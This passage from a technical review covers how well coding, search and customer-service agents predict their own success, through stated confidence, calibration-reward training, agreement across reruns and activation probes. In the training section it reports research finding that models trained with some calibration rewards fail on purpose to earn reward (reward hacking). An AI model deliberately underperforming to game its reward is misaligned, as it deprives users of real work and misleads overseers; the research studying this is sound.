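If the same runs are assessed at each point, the mean of calibrated estimates should stay constant, because the share of runs that will succeed doesn't change. Claude's mean fell from 64% to 17%, then rose to 61% when a new assessor saw the patch. Confidence decreased over the run for 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". One possible cause is that an unfinished run often has no working patch yet, which looks bad even if the agent is making good progress. The instruction to look for signs of confusion may also have contributed.

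The fall in confidence did little to help identify the runs that would fail. Average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell more in successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38 in failed ones. That difference has a p-value of 0.04 and is one of three tests, so it is weak evidence that Claude's confidence really falls more when a run will succeed. It doesn't support stopping runs when confidence drops. GPT's ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints because its estimates fell towards the base rate, but its AUROC stayed at 0.53.

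Gemini is a partial exception. Its AUROC rose to 0.64 in the second half of the run, although with only 22 successes the standard error is about 0.07. *Last Step Matters* also found more useful mid-run estimates on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. When each agent gave its own confidence at every step, three open models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through the run.

### Agents that rate their own runs

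Barkan and colleagues tested five OpenAI and five Claude configurations on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, the researchers told the agent how many it had used and asked for the probability that it would resolve the issue with the calls it had left. After submitting its patch, the agent gave a final estimate with the whole run still in its context. If an agent finished early, its last estimate was carried forward, so the AUROC at every step covered all the tasks. This keeps the comparison across steps fair, but a live monitor at step 40 would score only the runs still going.

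All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less so. The Sonnet models' AUROC improved during the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first separated those tasks from the ones they failed. Confidence on the failed tasks rose more slowly and later closed the gap. For most of the OpenAI configurations, AUROC improved step by step. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others in calibration or ranking.

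The final estimate had a significantly higher AUROC than the estimate after the first tool call for four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. Several Sonnet models also recovered when they reflected on their submitted patch. The prospective advantage in Kaddour's study therefore doesn't hold for coding agents in general. The two studies used different models and benchmarks, and Barkan's agents could remember what they had tried, which a reviewer with only the patch could not.

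Whether confidence rises or falls during a run also seems to depend on the set-up. Oh and colleagues argue that stated confidence becomes inflated as an agent's context grows. The Sonnet models fit that account, but Kaddour and colleagues' monitors became more doubtful as they read more. When Oh and colleagues averaged the agent's stated confidence over all turns of customer-service runs, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Kimi-K2.5 on retail tasks to 0.69 for GPT-4.1 on telecoms tasks.

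Barkan and colleagues also tested predictions on 1,140 short Python tasks. They turned off hidden reasoning for these tasks because a model could otherwise solve the problem before estimating its chance of success. Every model was overconfident, but most models' estimates distinguished the tasks they solved from those they failed better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although more capable Claude models were.

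A stated probability is of little use if it is unrelated to how the model behaves. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts that paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one. A threshold on the stated probability of success, fitted separately for each level of earnings so far, predicted nearly all of a model's decisions to accept or decline. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so the decisions were not the best available. However, the model wrote its estimate and its decision in the same line, so it may have made the decision fit the estimate.

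### Models released since mid-2026

No published study appears to have measured stated probabilities of success for agents built on models released since mid-2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 were found to be overconfident, but newer models may be less overconfident, more overconfident or underconfident.

The nearest evidence comes from Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, who asked agents to forecast their working time rather than their success. On 222 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly overestimated the time they would need. This evidence is only indirect, because a model could misjudge its working time and still predict success well.

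Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also varied what the models knew when they made a forecast, using ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 made forecasts from the task description alone, then with the documentation, and then with a sandbox to try things out in. The extra information did not consistently make either model's forecasts more accurate. Both models' forecasts already tended to be too long, and the extra information made Sol's longer.

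## Improving stated confidence by training and outcome feedback

Prompts can shift a model's stated confidence up or down. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, can go further by making the stated confidence part of the reward. The usual reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, regardless of stated confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer.

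### Why the Brier reward favours the true probability

Suppose an agent states a confidence $c$ and receives $1-(c-Y)^2$, which is 1 minus the squared error that the Brier score averages. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is

$$1 - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c = p$. Other plausible rewards lack this property. Under $1-|c-Y|$, the expected reward at $p = 0.6$ is $0.4 + 0.2c$, so the best confidence to state is 1.

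The Brier reward alone creates a different problem when the agent also chooses the answer. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns the full reward of 1, more than an honest attempt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore added a reward for being correct. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

$$R = Y - (c-Y)^2$$

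With $c = p$, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which grows with the chance of being right. At $p = 0.6$, an honest attempt now earns 0.36 and a deliberate failure earns 0. Replacing the squared error with log loss would not work, because the honest attempt would earn about −0.07. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that deliberate failure can earn more than an honest attempt once the weight on the squared error exceeds 1. They also found models failing selectively on ordinary datasets under rewards that allow it.

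Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer single questions, with the source texts already in the prompt. On HotpotQA, the model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.37 and 0.50 after training for correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other datasets, ECE averaged 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 without it.

### Agents that search or run code

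In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools make agents overconfident. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for maths, and measured its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

| Questions | Tool | Without the tool | Tool, by prompting | Tool, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
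| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 | Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Using search raised the model's confidence in wrong answers, while using Python lowered it. Xuan and colleagues argue that this happens because a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search returns results whether or not they are relevant. This is plausible, but the experiment tested each tool on a different kind of question, so the subject matter could also explain the difference. Even with Python, the model was about 87% to 92% confident in its wrong answers.

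They then trained search agents with several rewards. The results for the same 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions were as follows.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.519 | 0.600 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| RLCR with a third of the Brier penalty | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.313 | 0.677 |
| Margin-separated reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.699 |

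RLCR had by far the best calibration and ranking, but accuracy fell by almost half. Xuan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. An agent that fails on purpose can report low confidence in its answer, which makes a high AUROC easy to get. Honest attempts still provably get a higher expected reward, but on a hard question with a success probability of $p = 0.2$, the advantage is only 0.04, perhaps too little for a model to learn from. The margin-separated reward widens the gap by giving at least 1 for any correct answer and at most 0 for any wrong one.

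In three of the four rows, the ECE and the Brier score are equal or nearly equal. That happens when almost every confidence is 0 or 1, so the trained agents probably labeled answers right or wrong instead of stating graded probabilities.

A later comparison found the opposite result for accuracy. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to search and tested it on eight sets of questions. Accuracy was 37.0% after training for correctness, 36.7% with RLCR and 33.5% with the margin-separated reward. So the loss of accuracy seems to depend on the model and the training set-up as well as the reward.

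Xu and colleagues' own reward adds the stated confidence to the score for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. The reward doesn't change with confidence below 0.1 or above 0.9. If the probability $p$ that the answer is right is above one half, the agent maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of 0.9 or more, so the reward is not proper. Even so, training with it gave an ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.712, slightly better than RLCR's 0.188 and 0.682. Temperature scaling of the ordinary agent gave a lower ECE than either, 0.151, but an AUROC of only 0.538, so training was useful mainly for the ranking.

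### Training for the eventual outcome

All of these rewards compare the agent's confidence with the correctness of an answer it has just given or is about to give. Long tasks also require estimates at steps where the agent is not yet close to an answer. Hathidara scores the confidence at every step against the outcome of the whole run. Scoring it against the correctness of the current step would not help, because failing runs also contain many correct steps.

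The labels come from repeated attempts. In live training, the agent makes six attempts at each task, and every step of an attempt inherits its outcome. The reward for a step is

$$r = \bigl[1-(c-Y)^2\bigr] + 0.1 \cdot 4c(1-c) + 0.2\,e$$

where $e$ is 1 if the agent writes its confidence in the required format. The middle term keeps confidences away from 0 and 1. Training then reinforces a step according to

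$$A = (Y - \bar Y) + (r - \bar r)$$

where $\bar Y$ and $\bar r$ are averages over the six attempts. The first part rewards solving the task, and the second rewards a good estimate.

The middle term shifts the best confidence to state from the true chance of success, $p$, to $(p+0.2)/1.4$, so a true chance of 5% is best stated as 18%. Hathidara trained four versions live, two of which replace this term with one that rewards distance from the group's average confidence.

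Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct offline, on recorded runs from ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. Each game had only one recorded run, so this stage had no repeated attempts to compare. The table gives pooled AUROCs on runs held out from training.

| Signal | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
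| Stated confidence, trained | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step depth and output length, after training | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Low token entropy, untrained | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Low token entropy, trained | 0.660 | 0.399 | 0.430 |

Training raised the AUROC of stated confidence in all three environments, but a predictor that used only step depth and output length did better in two of them. After Hathidara removed the part of the trained confidence that depth and length could explain, the remainder had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, so the confidence contained some information beyond depth and length. The WebShop figures are based on only about 20 successful steps.

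Part of the improvement may also come from learning to state confidence in the required format. Hathidara replaced every missing confidence with 0.5, and in one WebShop test the untrained model gave a readable confidence only 8% of the time. When only steps with a readable confidence were counted, the untrained model's AUROC was 0.610 on ALFWorld and 0.619 on TextWorld, closer to the values after training.

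Before training, token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in every environment. After training it did worse, and on TextWorld and WebShop it fell below chance, meaning entropy tended to be lower on steps from failing runs than on steps from successful ones. Average entropy on ALFWorld had dropped from 0.145 to 0.025. The offline reward also gave the model credit for reproducing the recorded action, which may have made it certain of its choices whether or not they led to success.

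Hathidara compared six reward formulas on WebShop and found AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, too close to rank the formulas. One of the six, $1-|c-Y|$, is an improper scoring rule. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so these results can't show whether that formula calibrates as well as the proper ones.

### What the live agent learned

Live training on ALFWorld lowered ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the version of the reward. Most of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful runs. That share is lower than the agent's success rate of about 20% because failed runs contain many more steps. Stating 5.7% at every step would give an ECE near 0 and a Brier score of 0.054, compared with Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054 for the trained agents.

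The ranking also improved, though by less. Over the first three steps, pooled AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, while a control agent rewarded only for the format and for solving tasks reached 0.708. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The share of tasks the agent solved hardly changed.

Most of the gain came from recognising earlier which tasks the agent would fail. In one test, the untrained agent stated 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks when it always chose its most likely output. Training raised pooled AUROC at that step from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Within-task AUROC stayed near chance at the first step, and no trained version detectably improved on the untrained agent over the first three steps. Hathidara attributes this to training groups in which all six attempts had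 the same outcome. Training on these groups raises or lowers the agent's confidence on a task from the first step, but they contain no contrast between successful and failed attempts. Training also didn't help a user who can wait three steps and then keep the more promising half of the tasks. The tasks kept had a success rate of 36% with the untrained agent and 35% to 36% with the trained ones.

On TextWorld, live training raised within-task AUROC over the first three steps by 0.070 (0.010 to 0.130) on the tasks that allowed a paired comparison. Averaged over all usable tasks, it was still close to chance, at 0.476 before training, 0.506 after training and 0.517 for the format-only control. On WebShop, both agents solved under 2% of tasks, too few to judge.

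### A critic that keeps records

*Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback without changing any weights. Before the agent carries out an action, a separate instance of the model, the critic, estimates whether the action will advance the task. After the run, the same model reads the whole record five times and labels each step productive or unproductive by majority vote. For each step, the bank stores the task, the situation, the action, its result, the label and the critic's original estimate. For each new action, a text search finds the two most similar productive cases and the two most similar unproductive ones and adds them to the critic's prompt.

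The table compares this method, using GPT-5.4, with a critic that reasons before stating its confidence but has no bank. The labels come from fixed rules, such as checking whether a click matched the one in a human demonstration.

| Benchmark | ECE without and with bank | AUROC without and with bank | Brier score with bank | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (recorded web pages) | 0.459, 0.176 | 0.596, 0.704 | 0.206 | 0.156 |
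| Mind2Web-Live (live websites) | 0.412, 0.171 | 0.608, 0.764 | 0.225 | 0.211 |
| AMEX (phone apps) | 0.199, 0.183 | 0.765, 0.776 | 0.216 | 0.215 |
| InterCode-Bash (shell commands) | 0.339, 0.254 | 0.524, 0.635 | 0.301 | 0.242 |

The bank had the best or tied for best ECE, Brier score and AUROC in all twelve combinations of benchmark and model. The last column shows the score a critic would get by always giving the share of productive steps as its confidence. With GPT-5.4, the bank never beat that score, although a new user would not know the share in advance.

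Much of the gain in calibration remains when the records are chosen at random. On Mind2Web, removing the bank of records from Zeng and colleagues' own critic raised ECE from 0.176 to 0.318, but replacing the similar records in the prompt with random ones raised it only to 0.218. The critic may mainly learn from the records that its estimates tend to be too high. AUROC changed less, falling from 0.704 to 0.672 when the bank was removed.

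The critic predicts whether a step is productive, not whether the run will succeed, so its estimates have the combination problem described earlier. Zeng and colleagues simulated a perfect reviewer who corrected the three steps with the lowest confidence in each Mind2Web task. The success rate was 23.7% when the steps were chosen by the bank's estimates, 22.6% when they were chosen by the critic that reasoned without a bank, and 34.9% with an ideal choice of steps.

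### Tests on frontier-scale agents

Xuan, Xu, Hathidara and their colleagues trained agents with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, far below frontier scale. In Hathidara's only test above 7 billion parameters, pooled AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, a difference that could be chance (−0.016 to 0.073). The agents trained on run outcomes also failed most of their tasks, so lowering every estimate was enough to improve their calibration. An agent that usually succeeds would have to learn to identify its rare failures, and repeated attempts at a task it nearly always solves would seldom produce a failure to learn from.

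The Critic Experience Bank comes closest to a test on a frontier model, since it used GPT-5.4, a large commercial model, though older than GPT-6 Astra. The method needs only text input and output, so users of closed models can apply it themselves. Outcome training requires access to the weights, which only the developer has for those models.

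## Agreement across reruns, with and without side effects

Agreement across reruns can be a misleading sign that an agent will succeed, because it may repeat a mistake as reliably as a correct solution, and because one run can change the conditions for the next.

### What to compare

The simplest comparison uses final answers. If $k$ runs of a task give the answers $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the vote share is the fraction that gave the most common one:

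$$s = \max_a \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

Exact matching treats "Lisbon" and "Lisbon, Portugal" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by first grouping answers with the same meaning, usually with a language model as the judge. If group $c$ contains a share $q_c$ of the runs, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c q_c \ln q_c$$

It is 0 when all the answers mean the same and grows as they scatter.

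Graph-based agreement also allows for partial similarity. Each run is a point, and the line between runs $i$ and $j$ has a weight $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 that expresses how similar they are. A run's degree, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1, is its average similarity to the others:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}$$

The average degree measures how much the runs agree on the task. More elaborate versions use the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the weights to estimate how many separate groups the runs form.

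The weights can also come from the agent's actions. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, and Bouchard and Chauhan both use edit distance (ED), the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of action names into the other. With $T_i$ and $T_j$ actions in the two runs,

$$w_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\text{ED}(i,j)}{\max(T_i, T_j)}$$

Suppose one run searches for flights, checks a price and books, while another searches twice, then checks a price and books. One deletion makes the sequences equal and the longer one has four actions, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Bouchard and Chauhan's action-set consistency instead divides the number of action types that both runs used by the number that either used, which gives 3/3 = 1. Both scores leave out the arguments of the tool calls, so neither would change if the second run had booked the wrong flight.

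Comparing closing messages has a similar weakness, because every run can end with "Your booking is confirmed" even if the agent booked different flights. Comparing the final state of the database avoids this. Bouchard and Chauhan also have a separate language model read two complete runs and judge whether they reached the same outcome, without being given the correct outcome. The trajectory equivalence rate is the share of reruns that this model judges equivalent to the main run.

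### A score for the task or for the run

Vote share gives every run of a task the same score, so its within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5. Degree can differ between runs of the same task. With exact matching, a run's degree is the share of the other runs that gave the same answer.

The difference matters, for example, when an agent runs two tasks ten times each. On task A, it gives the right answer six times and a different wrong answer in each of the other four runs. On task B, it gives the same wrong answer nine times and the right answer once.

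| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Vote share | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy (lower means more agreement) | 1.23 | 0.33 |
| Average degree | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Degree of a correct run | 0.56 | 0 |
| Degree of a wrong run | 0 | 0.89 |

All three task-level measures make task B look safer. The degree separates right from wrong runs perfectly on task A, but on task B it rates every wrong run as more reliable than every right one. A user who accepts an answer only when three new runs agree would accept one about 22% of the time on task A and about 73% of the time on task B, where the accepted answer would almost always be wrong.

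### How often agents agree on a wrong answer

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where a model's ten runs used at most two different action sequences, and 41% to 65% where they used four or more. Between 5.5% and 10% of questions resembled task B, with few action sequences and a wrong majority answer. These questions made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors but 25% of Llama 3.1 70B's, so agreement may be less useful for spotting a more consistent model's errors.

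Agreement across reruns predicted a wrong majority answer with an AUROC ranging from 0.62 for Claude to 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best of several agreement measures for each model. They also compare different questions, and much of their signal came from how hard each question was. After Mehta controlled for how often all four models answered a question correctly, the correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude.

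Llama's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 87.2% when counting only the 54% of questions on which three runs agreed. GPT-5 and Claude reached about 88% with the same filter, but Gemini improved only from 72.2% to 73.4%. Taking the majority answer on every question added at most two points for any model, a small gain that Mehta attributes to errors that recur from run to run. Voting helps when wrong answers differ between runs, as on task A.

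Agreement also depends on settings that may have little effect on success. On 20 questions, raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased Claude's average number of different action sequences from 1.0 to 1.7, while accuracy stayed at 85%. Gemini at first produced identical sequences in more than 99% of runs because the service did not fully apply the temperature setting, so that agreement was not evidence of confidence.

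Yagubyan reports a link between agreement across reruns and success for agents that call tools. Six models ran 19 small tasks ten times each. Runs were correct 90% of the time where tool sequences were most similar, compared with 61% where they were less similar. This difference is partly due to the scoring, which counted a run as correct only if it called all the required tools. Agreement in the tools' arguments did not predict correctness, but that finding may not carry over to tasks where a single wrong date makes a booking useless.

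### Sampling error and cost

If a proportion $p$ of possible runs would match a given answer, the standard error of the share measured in $k$ independent runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

With eight runs and $p$ near one half, the standard error is about 0.18, so a measured agreement of 0.5 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.15 to 0.85. With three runs, it is 0.29. Halving the error requires four times as many runs.

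Vote share is also biased upward, because the most common answer is chosen after the runs. If two answers are equally likely, the true share of each is 0.5, but the vote share from eight runs averages 0.64. Mehta bounds the sampling error at 0.43 for ten runs and 0.30 for twenty. The proof treats the answer as fixed in advance, so the bound does not cover this bias.

Three runs of a HotpotQA question cost Mehta $0.03 to $0.15. Coding runs are much longer. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) used 25.58 billion tokens for 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, or about 426,000 per run. At that rate, eight runs of one task would take about 3.4 million tokens. Comparing the runs costs much less, about $0.002 per task with Bouchard and Chauhan's equivalence judge. Measuring agreement is therefore most practical when someone is already running a task several times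 for another reason.

### Repeated success and pass^k

The customer-service benchmark $\tau$-bench, the predecessor of $\tau^2$-bench, introduced a measure called pass^k for the chance that $k$ attempts at a task all succeed. If the agent solved task $i$ in $c_i$ of $m$ runs, the estimate over $N$ tasks is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ runs in which every run succeeds. For $k = 3$, it is 20/120, or 0.17, on task A and 0 on task B. Unlike agreement, pass^k requires outcome labels, so it can measure an agent's reliability on a benchmark but cannot give a confidence estimate for a new task whose result nobody has checked.

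According to Mehta, GPT-4o solved 60% of $\tau$-bench tasks in a single attempt and 25% eight times in a row. If each attempt at every task had an independent 60% chance of success, the second figure would be below 2%. The agent must therefore solve some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

### How much runs vary

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models with two sets of agent software, each at two temperatures. They ran every combination ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each combination, the success rates of the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results on individual tasks varied much more. DeepSWE-preview, one of the agents, averaged a 34.4% success rate. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

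An agent's average success rate can stay stable across reruns even when the tasks it solves change. In *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced the coding agent of that name, the agent solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of tasks in each of six passes over a smaller version of SWE-bench, but solved 32.7% at least once across the six.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the runs identical. Rounding in parallel computation and the grouping of requests on a server can still change which token has the highest probability. In one pair of runs on a Django task at temperature 0, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "search" and the other with "check". The "search" run searched a single file and inserted its code in the wrong place, while the "check" run searched the whole directory and solved the task. Runs usually diverged within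 the first 1% of their tokens.

Systems with similar success rates may also differ in how much their reruns agree. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that two coding agents solved similar shares of tasks but differed more than tenfold in consistency. This is only loose support, because the paper measured consistency across different tasks rather than across reruns of the same task, and the gap disappeared when the measure used raw features of the runs.

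### When one run changes the next

Mehta's agents searched a fixed collection of articles, so no run could affect another. He notes that a database shared between runs would break this independence. Oh and colleagues include the database in the state that an agent's actions update, so a second run starts from a different state unless someone restores the original state.

Suppose a customer wants a flight to Denver on Friday for at most $200. One seat is left at $180, and all other seats cost $240. The agent handles such requests perfectly, and its first run books the $180 seat. Three reruns on the same database, where that seat is now taken, correctly report that no flight is available within the limit. The first run agrees with none of the reruns, and "no flight" has a vote share of 0.75, although only the first run achieved the task. Every rerun would have booked the seat if it had started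 from the original state.

A shared state can also create false agreement. If the first run wrongly cancels the customer's return flight, later runs find it already cancelled and may end with the same database, even if they would not have cancelled it themselves.

A valid rerun needs a snapshot of everything the agent can read or change, taken before the first run and restored before each later one. The snapshot includes files, records, login sessions and any memory the agent keeps between tasks. If the agent booked a flight in the first run, cancelling the booking is not an adequate reset, because it may leave a fee or let another passenger take the seat. Fares, search results and other outside data must also stay the same, and the clock must be reset, since a free cancellation period may expire between two runs. Emails, payments and deletions in other companies' systems must go to a stand-in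 for the real service, because restoring a local snapshot does not undo them.

An agent's scores can vary between runs even when the environment is properly reset. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, restores an identical starting state before each run. One model's score on one task still ranged from 0 to 0.679. On an expense task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third.

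### Substitutes for a full rerun

When an exact rerun is impossible or too expensive, an evaluator can control part of the environment or repeat only part of the run. The evaluator can score reruns by comparing final database states, but must still reset the database between runs.

| Method | What it holds fixed or compares | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Containers (isolated copies of software and files) | The starting state inside the container | Live websites, outside services and messages already sent |
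| Simulated tools | The response to each call, with no real side effects | Faults and rules that the simulation lacks |
| Resampling the next action without executing it | The history up to that action | The consequences of a different action, including recovery |
| Branching from a checkpoint | The history and environment up to the checkpoint | Variation before the checkpoint |
| Comparing final database states | The records after each run | What the agent told the user, and effects outside the database |

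Yagubyan used ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. A simulated person is harder to keep consistent. In $\tau^2$-bench, the simulated customer can reply differently if the agent asks a slightly different question. Bouchard and Chauhan point out that agreement between such runs measures the consistency of the agent and the customer together.

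Bouchard and Chauhan tested next-action resampling to isolate the agent. They took GPT-4o-mini's recorded runs on 50 airline tasks, kept the history fixed at each of 647 decisions, and drew five new actions without executing them. The new action had the same name as the original 92% of the time. The method's best score had an AUROC of 0.588, compared with 0.647 for the trajectory equivalence rate on complete reruns. They conclude that complete reruns appear to give a stronger signal. The evidence is weak, because only 12 of the 50 runs succeeded and the best of their other five measures on complete reruns reached 0.56.

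Branching restarts the agent several times from the same step, with the conversation and environment restored. Counting the successful branches, as described earlier, requires outcome labels. Without labels, branching shows only whether the continuations agree. If the agent chose the wrong file at step 2, branches from step 10 may all agree on a patch to that file.

The checker in $\tau^2$-bench could be adapted to measure whether reruns end in the same database state. It replays a run's tool calls in a fresh copy of the database, computes a short code (a hash) from the result and compares it with the code for the correct final state. Comparing the codes from two runs instead would measure agreement without a correct answer. This comparison can be too strict, because a different timestamp or booking number changes the code. It can also be too lenient, because two runs that change nothing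 always match, even if one refused the request and the other gave the customer false information.

### Tests on benchmarks that keep state

The main evidence comes from Bouchard and Chauhan, who compared one run at temperature 0 with three at temperature 0.7 on $\tau^2$-bench and on multi-step tasks from BFCL-v4, a tool-use benchmark. The table shows the best of six agreement measures for each model on the 50 airline tasks. The last column shows the result of ranking the same runs by number of tool calls, with fewer calls counting as higher confidence.

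| Model | Best agreement measure | AUROC (95% interval) | AUROC of tool-call count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Trajectory equivalence | 0.65 (0.46 to 0.81) | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Action set | 0.82 (0.69 to 0.93) | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trajectory equivalence | 0.58 (0.38 to 0.76) | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Trajectory equivalence | 0.87 (0.73 to 0.98) | 0.69 |
| MiniMax-M3 | Order of actions | 0.74 (0.59 to 0.88) | 0.76 |

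For three of the five models, counting tool calls did at least as well as the best agreement measure and required no reruns. This comparison favours agreement, because the best of its six measures was picked after the results were known. Agreement did much better than the count only for Qwen3.5-9B. On BFCL-v4, agreement in actions or outcomes reached about 0.71 to 0.77 for four of the models.

Agreement predicted success worst where the agent usually failed. On telecoms tasks, GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 11% of the time, and its trajectory equivalence rate had an AUROC of 0.34, well below chance. Most comparisons on those tasks were between two failures. Across all the $\tau^2$-bench runs, the judge rated two successful runs equivalent 95% of the time, a success and a failure 22% of the time, and two failures 40% of the time.

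These rates suggest when a successful run will agree with other attempts at the same task more often than a failed run will. If the rates held for every task and the agent's chance of success were $p$, a successful run would agree with another attempt with probability $0.95p + 0.22(1-p)$, and a failed run with probability $0.22p + 0.40(1-p)$. The first is larger only when $p$ is above about 0.2. Below that, successes are rare and would agree with other attempts less often than failures would, as on task B. This calculation is rough because failures probably resemble one another much more on some tasks than on others.

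The judge is also least tested on pairs of failed runs. Bouchard and Chauhan checked it against database states on 1,365 pairs. They found that 88% of the pairs it labelled equivalent were equivalent, and that it identified 93% of the equivalent pairs. They excluded pairs in which both runs ended in a wrong state, because the benchmark's pass-or-fail check cannot show whether two wrong states are the same.

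More reruns might help. Averaged over the 15 combinations of model and $\tau^2$-bench domain, the AUROC of trajectory equivalence rose from 0.63 with one rerun to 0.68 with three, and several curves were still rising at that point. But each task contributed only one scored run, so within-task AUROC is undefined.

There is little evidence from other stateful settings. Mehta also ran the four models five times on 50 SWE-bench tasks, but had success rates for only ten of those tasks, so that experiment measures variation between runs without testing whether it predicts success. Both of Bouchard and Chauhan's benchmarks run in simulated environments that an evaluator can recreate for every attempt. No published test appears to cover agents working on live systems, where resets are incomplete and some actions can't be undone.

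## Probes on the model's hidden activations

A trained probe adds only a small calculation to a single run, while measuring agreement between runs requires completing several. Mammen and colleagues estimate that their probe would take less than 0.05 milliseconds on a standard graphics processor. Most of the work is in building the probe and finding out what it has learned to detect.

### Building a probe

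A probe's designer first chooses which token and layer to take activations from. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activation at a token can reflect only that token and the text before it. For an estimate after an action, researchers usually take the action's last token. For an estimate before the model writes anything, they take a token at the end of the prompt. The best layer varies between models. In *Claim Laundering*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tried every second layer of 32-layer models and got the best results on phone tasks between 55% and 75% of the way up. They chose the layer using only the training data, because picking the one that does best on the test runs would inflate the test score.

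The next step is to collect activations from labelled runs. Software that serves models usually discards activations immediately after use, so researchers recover them by replaying the runs with teacher forcing, as described earlier. The replayed tokens must match the original run exactly, or the activations will differ.

A run has one activation for each step. The designer can average them into a single list of numbers, which suits an estimate made at the end, or train a separate probe for each step number, which suits a live monitor. Probes for later steps have fewer runs to learn from because some runs end earlier.

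An activation may hold far more numbers than there are runs. Mammen and colleagues had 200 Bash tasks, which left only about 160 runs for each fit, and an activation can hold 5,120 numbers. They rescaled each number to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training runs. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the first 64 directions. PCA ignores the outcome labels, so it can discard a direction that varies little but separates successes from failures.

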